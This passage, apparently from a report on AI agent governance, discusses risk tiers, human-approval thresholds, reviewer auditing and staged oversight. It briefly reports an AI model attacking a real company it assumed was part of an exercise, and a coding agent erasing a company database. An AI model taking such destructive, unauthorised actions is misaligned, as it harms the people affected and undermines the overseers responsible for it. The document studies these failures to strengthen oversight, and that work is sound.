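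NIBIB's presentation suggests that a team that can't produce enough evidence may have to redefine what the model is for, which changes the risk and therefore the evidence required. Similarly, if the furniture company can't show that its payments agent is reliable enough to pay £20,000 invoices, it could let the agent pay only those under £500.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations, so its recommendations are not legally binding. The current version is *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated in June.

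IMDA separates factors that affect the impact of a failure from factors that affect its likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the setting can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them, and whether anyone can undo the changes. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted content, and reliance on outside suppliers. In this scheme, most of what determines efficacy affects impact, while autonomy affects likelihood. IMDA doesn't assign weights to the factors.

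IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and cases that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear, and reviewers of high-risk actions can be required to write a justification. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default. IMDA also prefers access controls to written instructions, because an agent can ignore an instruction not to use a tool that it can still access.

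The framework includes examples from companies. The drugmaker MSD grades whole agents on five levels of agency, and the higher levels need a more demanding internal review. Dayos, a business software company, grades types of task. It scored every kind of IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review at each step was realistic:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Oversight |
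|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Repairs to connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix; an engineer approves it |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, software releases | The agent takes no action |

The strictest tier is a ban rather than a more careful review, which is sensible if Green's doubts about reviewers are even partly justified. The lightest tier looks weaker, for two reasons. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but revoking access doesn't make someone forget a confidential file they have read. The person who confirms the agent's proposal also requested the access, so they have little reason to refuse.

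Tencent sets different approval rules for different actions in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. Reading a file needs no approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a system command can be permanent for a project or a particular command. This is a little surprising because a system command can delete files as well as edit them. Tencent partly compensates with a monitor that can require new approval when a command resembles an approved one but does something riskier, such as writing a file after downloading a web page.

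Khoo and colleagues argue that systems with more capabilities need stricter controls, particularly when those capabilities have a significant impact. They sort the safeguards for each risk into three levels by how critical they are, and an organisation must adopt the "cardinal" ones. The organisation can therefore set requirements for a specific capability, such as making payments, without first calculating a score for the whole agent.

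### A formula that multiplies impact by autonomy

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, do calculate a score for the whole agent. They designed their method for banks, which already keep inventories of their financial models and sort them into tiers by how much is at stake. Their formula is

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T.$$

$I$ is the agent's impact, rated from 1 to 10 by the most harm a wrong output could do. $A$ is its autonomy, rated from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. $T$ is the total of points for the agent's tools, capped at 20: 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes, and 5 for each that makes irreversible ones.

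Agents that score at least 28.5 out of a possible 38 go into Tier 1, those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 go into Tier 2, and the rest go into Tier 3. A Tier 1 agent must pass tests with malicious instructions and extreme tool inputs, and the bank must collect at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring. Before running a Tier 3 agent, the bank only has to check the distribution of the agent's outputs.

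Because impact is multiplied by autonomy, low autonomy can cancel out high impact. An agent with impact 10 and autonomy 1 gets $10 \times 1 = 10$, the same as one with impact 2 and autonomy 5. Even with the maximum tool score, the high-impact agent reaches only $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 20 = 14$, so it is always in Tier 3.

Going from full autonomy to approval of every action divides the product by five. For the product to represent expected harm, approval would have to prevent 80% of the harm. In the experiment on presenting AI advice, people rejected only 35% to 44% of wrong advice under the two presentations described earlier. Bank staff checking payments may do much better, but Narayanan and Nagaraj give no evidence that approval is as effective as their formula implies.

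Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's definition of impact as the maximum potential harm, an agent can have impact 10 and autonomy 1 together, since a careless reviewer can still approve the worst trade. Their example of impact 10 might suggest otherwise, because it is direct access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation, while autonomy 1 means that a person confirms everything. But if adding a confirmation step lowers the impact score as well as the autonomy score, the formula counts the same safeguard twice.

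The tool score has problems too. Narayanan and Nagaraj show that tools contribute at most 8 points, which isn't enough to reach Tier 2 without a contribution from impact and autonomy. They say they prove a broader claim, that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but an agent with impact 7 and autonomy 3 is a counterexample. It starts with 12.6 points. Thirteen tools that only read internal data add $0.4 \times 6.5 = 2.6$, which brings the score to exactly 15.2 and moves the agent from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

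The cap stops an agent with dozens of harmless tools from reaching the top tier, as intended. But it also gives 40 tools for reading internal dashboards the same score as four tools for making wire transfers.

### A minimum based on impact alone

A simple fix is to set a minimum tier by impact, whatever the agent's autonomy. Suppose impact 9 or 10 always means Tier 1, and impact 6 to 8 means at least Tier 2. The bank calculates the tier from the formula, then applies either that tier or the minimum, whichever is stricter. The table assumes that each agent has a tool score of 10.

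| Agent | Impact | Autonomy | Score | Tier by formula | Tier with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes large transfers after a person approves each one | 10 | 1 | 10.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Tidies internal notes unsupervised | 2 | 5 | 10.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Values collateral, with a daily review | 7 | 3 | 16.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Trades without review | 10 | 5 | 34.0 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum fixes the formula's main error by separating the transfer agent from the note-tidying agent. But it makes the impact score much more important. A manager who wants to avoid the Tier 1 tests has a strong incentive to score an agent's impact as 8 instead of 9, and raters already disagree about such broad judgements. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the business owner to assign the score and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it, which would help.

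The minimum also gives the bank less reason to add human approval, because the transfer agent stays in Tier 1 with or without it. The bank could avoid this by using impact to decide how thoroughly to test an agent, and autonomy to decide how much supervision it needs in use. The tests would then provide some protection if the reviewer was careless.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Whether to review a particular action depends on more than its possible harm. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, $d$ the probability that a reviewer catches the error, and $c$ the cost of the review. On average, a review prevents a loss of $p \times L \times d$, so it is worth doing when

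$$p \times L \times d > c.$$

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs \$5. The review pays for itself if

$$L > \frac{5}{0.01 \times 0.7} \approx \$714.$$

A person should therefore check a \$2,000 refund but not a \$50 one. The threshold changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Situation | Review if the loss could exceed |
|---|---|
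| Original assumptions | \$714 |
| The reviewer catches only 35% of errors | \$1,429 |
| A tired reviewer catches only 10% | \$5,000 |
| The agent gets only 0.1% of its actions wrong | \$7,143 |

A worse reviewer should check fewer actions because the reviews prevent less harm for the same money. The organisation has to reduce the harm that the reviewer misses by other means, such as a lower spending limit or a better model.

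The same rule applies to adding a second reviewer. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, the second raises the share caught by 21 percentage points, from 70% to 91%. If the second review also costs \$5, it is worthwhile for losses above about \$2,381. An organisation could therefore require no review for losses below \$714, one reviewer for losses up to \$2,381 and two reviewers above that.

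Reviewers also reject correct actions, which the simple rule ignores. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a share $f$ of correct actions, and each mistaken rejection costs $w$, the review is worth doing when

$$p \times L \times d > c + (1-p) \times f \times w.$$

With one presentation in the advice experiment, people rejected 35% of wrong advice and 23% of correct advice. If a reviewer had the same rejection rates, and each mistaken rejection cost \$20 in delay, the threshold would rise to about \$2,730.

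For reversible actions, $L$ should include only what the organisation can't recover later. If an agent sends \$10,000 to the wrong department and someone can retrieve \$9,500 of it the next day, the relevant loss is \$500, and a check afterwards is enough. Reversibility therefore determines whether a check after the action can replace one before it.

The rule is least reliable for rare disasters. A \$1 billion loss with a probability of one in a million justifies a \$5 review, since the expected saving is \$700. If the probability is one in a billion, the saving is only 70 cents. Hardly anyone can tell these probabilities apart for a new agent, but a minimum level of oversight based on impact doesn't require estimating them.

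### Small actions that add up

An agent that takes thousands of small actions can do a lot of damage without any single action crossing the threshold for review. Suppose it places 10,000 orders, each with a 1% chance of an error that loses \$100. Reviewing an order would save only 70 cents on average, so nobody reviews any of them, and the expected loss across all the orders is \$10,000.

If the errors are unrelated, the company should still leave the orders unreviewed, because reviewing all 10,000 would cost \$50,000 and save \$7,000. The decision changes if the errors have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has misread the price list, in which case every order is wrong. The expected loss is still \$10,000, but the company now has a 1% chance of losing \$1 million. A single \$5 review of the price list before the orders go out would save \$7,000 on average.

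An agent could also split one large action into small ones, whether or not anyone intended it to. A \$7,000 payment is well above the \$714 threshold, but ten \$700 payments would each fall just below it. The company should therefore apply the rule to both single payments and running totals, such as everything the agent pays one supplier in a week.

Random samples are another cheap way to catch repeated mistakes. Suppose a fault affects 10% of the agent's orders and a reviewer recognises a faulty order 70% of the time. If the reviewer checks 50 random orders, the chance of catching at least one faulty order is

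$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.7)^{50} \approx 97\%.$$

That costs \$250 instead of \$50,000. It works well for mistakes that the company can correct afterwards, or when the reviewer checks the sample before the rest of the orders go out. It would protect poorly against a single disastrous order, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's study of tool calls and its coding agent, Claude Code, found that people were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or looking for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced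 users, who give the agent more freedom.

These figures compare tasks by complexity, not by consequence. A task as complex as writing a compiler may harm nobody, while a single line of code can do serious harm by deleting a customer database. The drop from 87% to 67% is therefore not evidence that people supervise dangerous actions less, although it would be worrying if more complex tasks also tended to have higher stakes.

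Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between two user messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

The reasons for the interruptions make them weaker evidence of safety. In 32% of cases, users wanted to add missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to continue by themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but many interruptions look like attempts to get the work done faster. The users were also mostly programmers, who can test code before they release it, whereas a company can't test a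 bank transfer in the same way.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic recommends training models to do this. Such questions can't replace an outside check, because an agent asks only when it recognises that something is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, kept attacking a real company because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

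### Should a person approve every action?

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require human approval for every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer them to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. The argument about friction is convincing, because if each approval took 30 seconds, a person would need more than eight hours to approve 1,000 actions and would probably stop reading the requests long before the end.

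But monitoring works only if the person has time to intervene. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, while the Cursor agent erased a company's database in nine seconds. For a severe, irreversible action, the check has to happen before the agent acts.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would take far less work than requiring it for every action. Anthropic found that about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take about four minutes per 1,000 calls. Many of them may not need approval either, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and an email that only thanks the customer is hardly dangerous. A good rule would therefore require approval when an action is both irreversible and potentially harmful.

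The 0.8% is an average across Anthropic's customers, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. A payments agent would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Claude judged whether each action was reversible, and could have missed irreversible ones that looked harmless, such as changing a supplier's bank details. An organisation could reduce that risk by listing in advance the tools that need approval, so that the decision doesn't depend on how the agent describes its own action.

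### Checking the reviewers

How well an approval requirement works depends on how carefully people review what they approve. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, since very few rejections or very quick decisions may mean they are approving everything without reading it.

A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, highlights a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. But if an agent is wrong only 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of its requests.

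A low rejection rate also takes many requests to become informative. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and rejects nothing else would reject 0.7% of this agent's requests. After 100 requests, there would still be about a 50% chance that this reviewer had rejected nothing, just like a reviewer who approved everything. After 500 requests, the chance would fall to about 3%.

The organisation could find out sooner by planting known mistakes in the queue, with the actions disabled so an approval does no harm. With 20 planted mistakes, the careful reviewer would catch 14 on average and the careless one none. The test would also give a realistic value of $d$ for the review rule, which otherwise relies on a guess. The planted mistakes would need to resemble the agent's real ones, because a reviewer who notices an absurd payment of \$9 million may still miss two swapped digits in an account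 number.

### Loosening oversight in stages

IMDA recommends that organisations roll agents out gradually and monitor them continuously. Suppose a clinic does this with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

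At every stage, the short list limits how much harm a mistake can do. But relaxing oversight depends on experience, which mainly helps to estimate how likely mistakes are. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing such a record. If the physician notices only 70% of errors, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, even if the physician catches every error.

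An error rate of 3% may be acceptable for a cream that might irritate the skin, particularly if the patient can stop using it. It would be far too high for a medicine that can kill at the wrong dose. The clinic could use the same stages for such a medicine, but it would need to keep requiring prior approval for much longer. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one prescription in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every mistake would have to check about 30,000 in a row without finding one.

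If the clinic replaces the underlying model after the 500th patient, or adds tablets to the list of treatments, the physician should go back to approving prescriptions before patients receive them.
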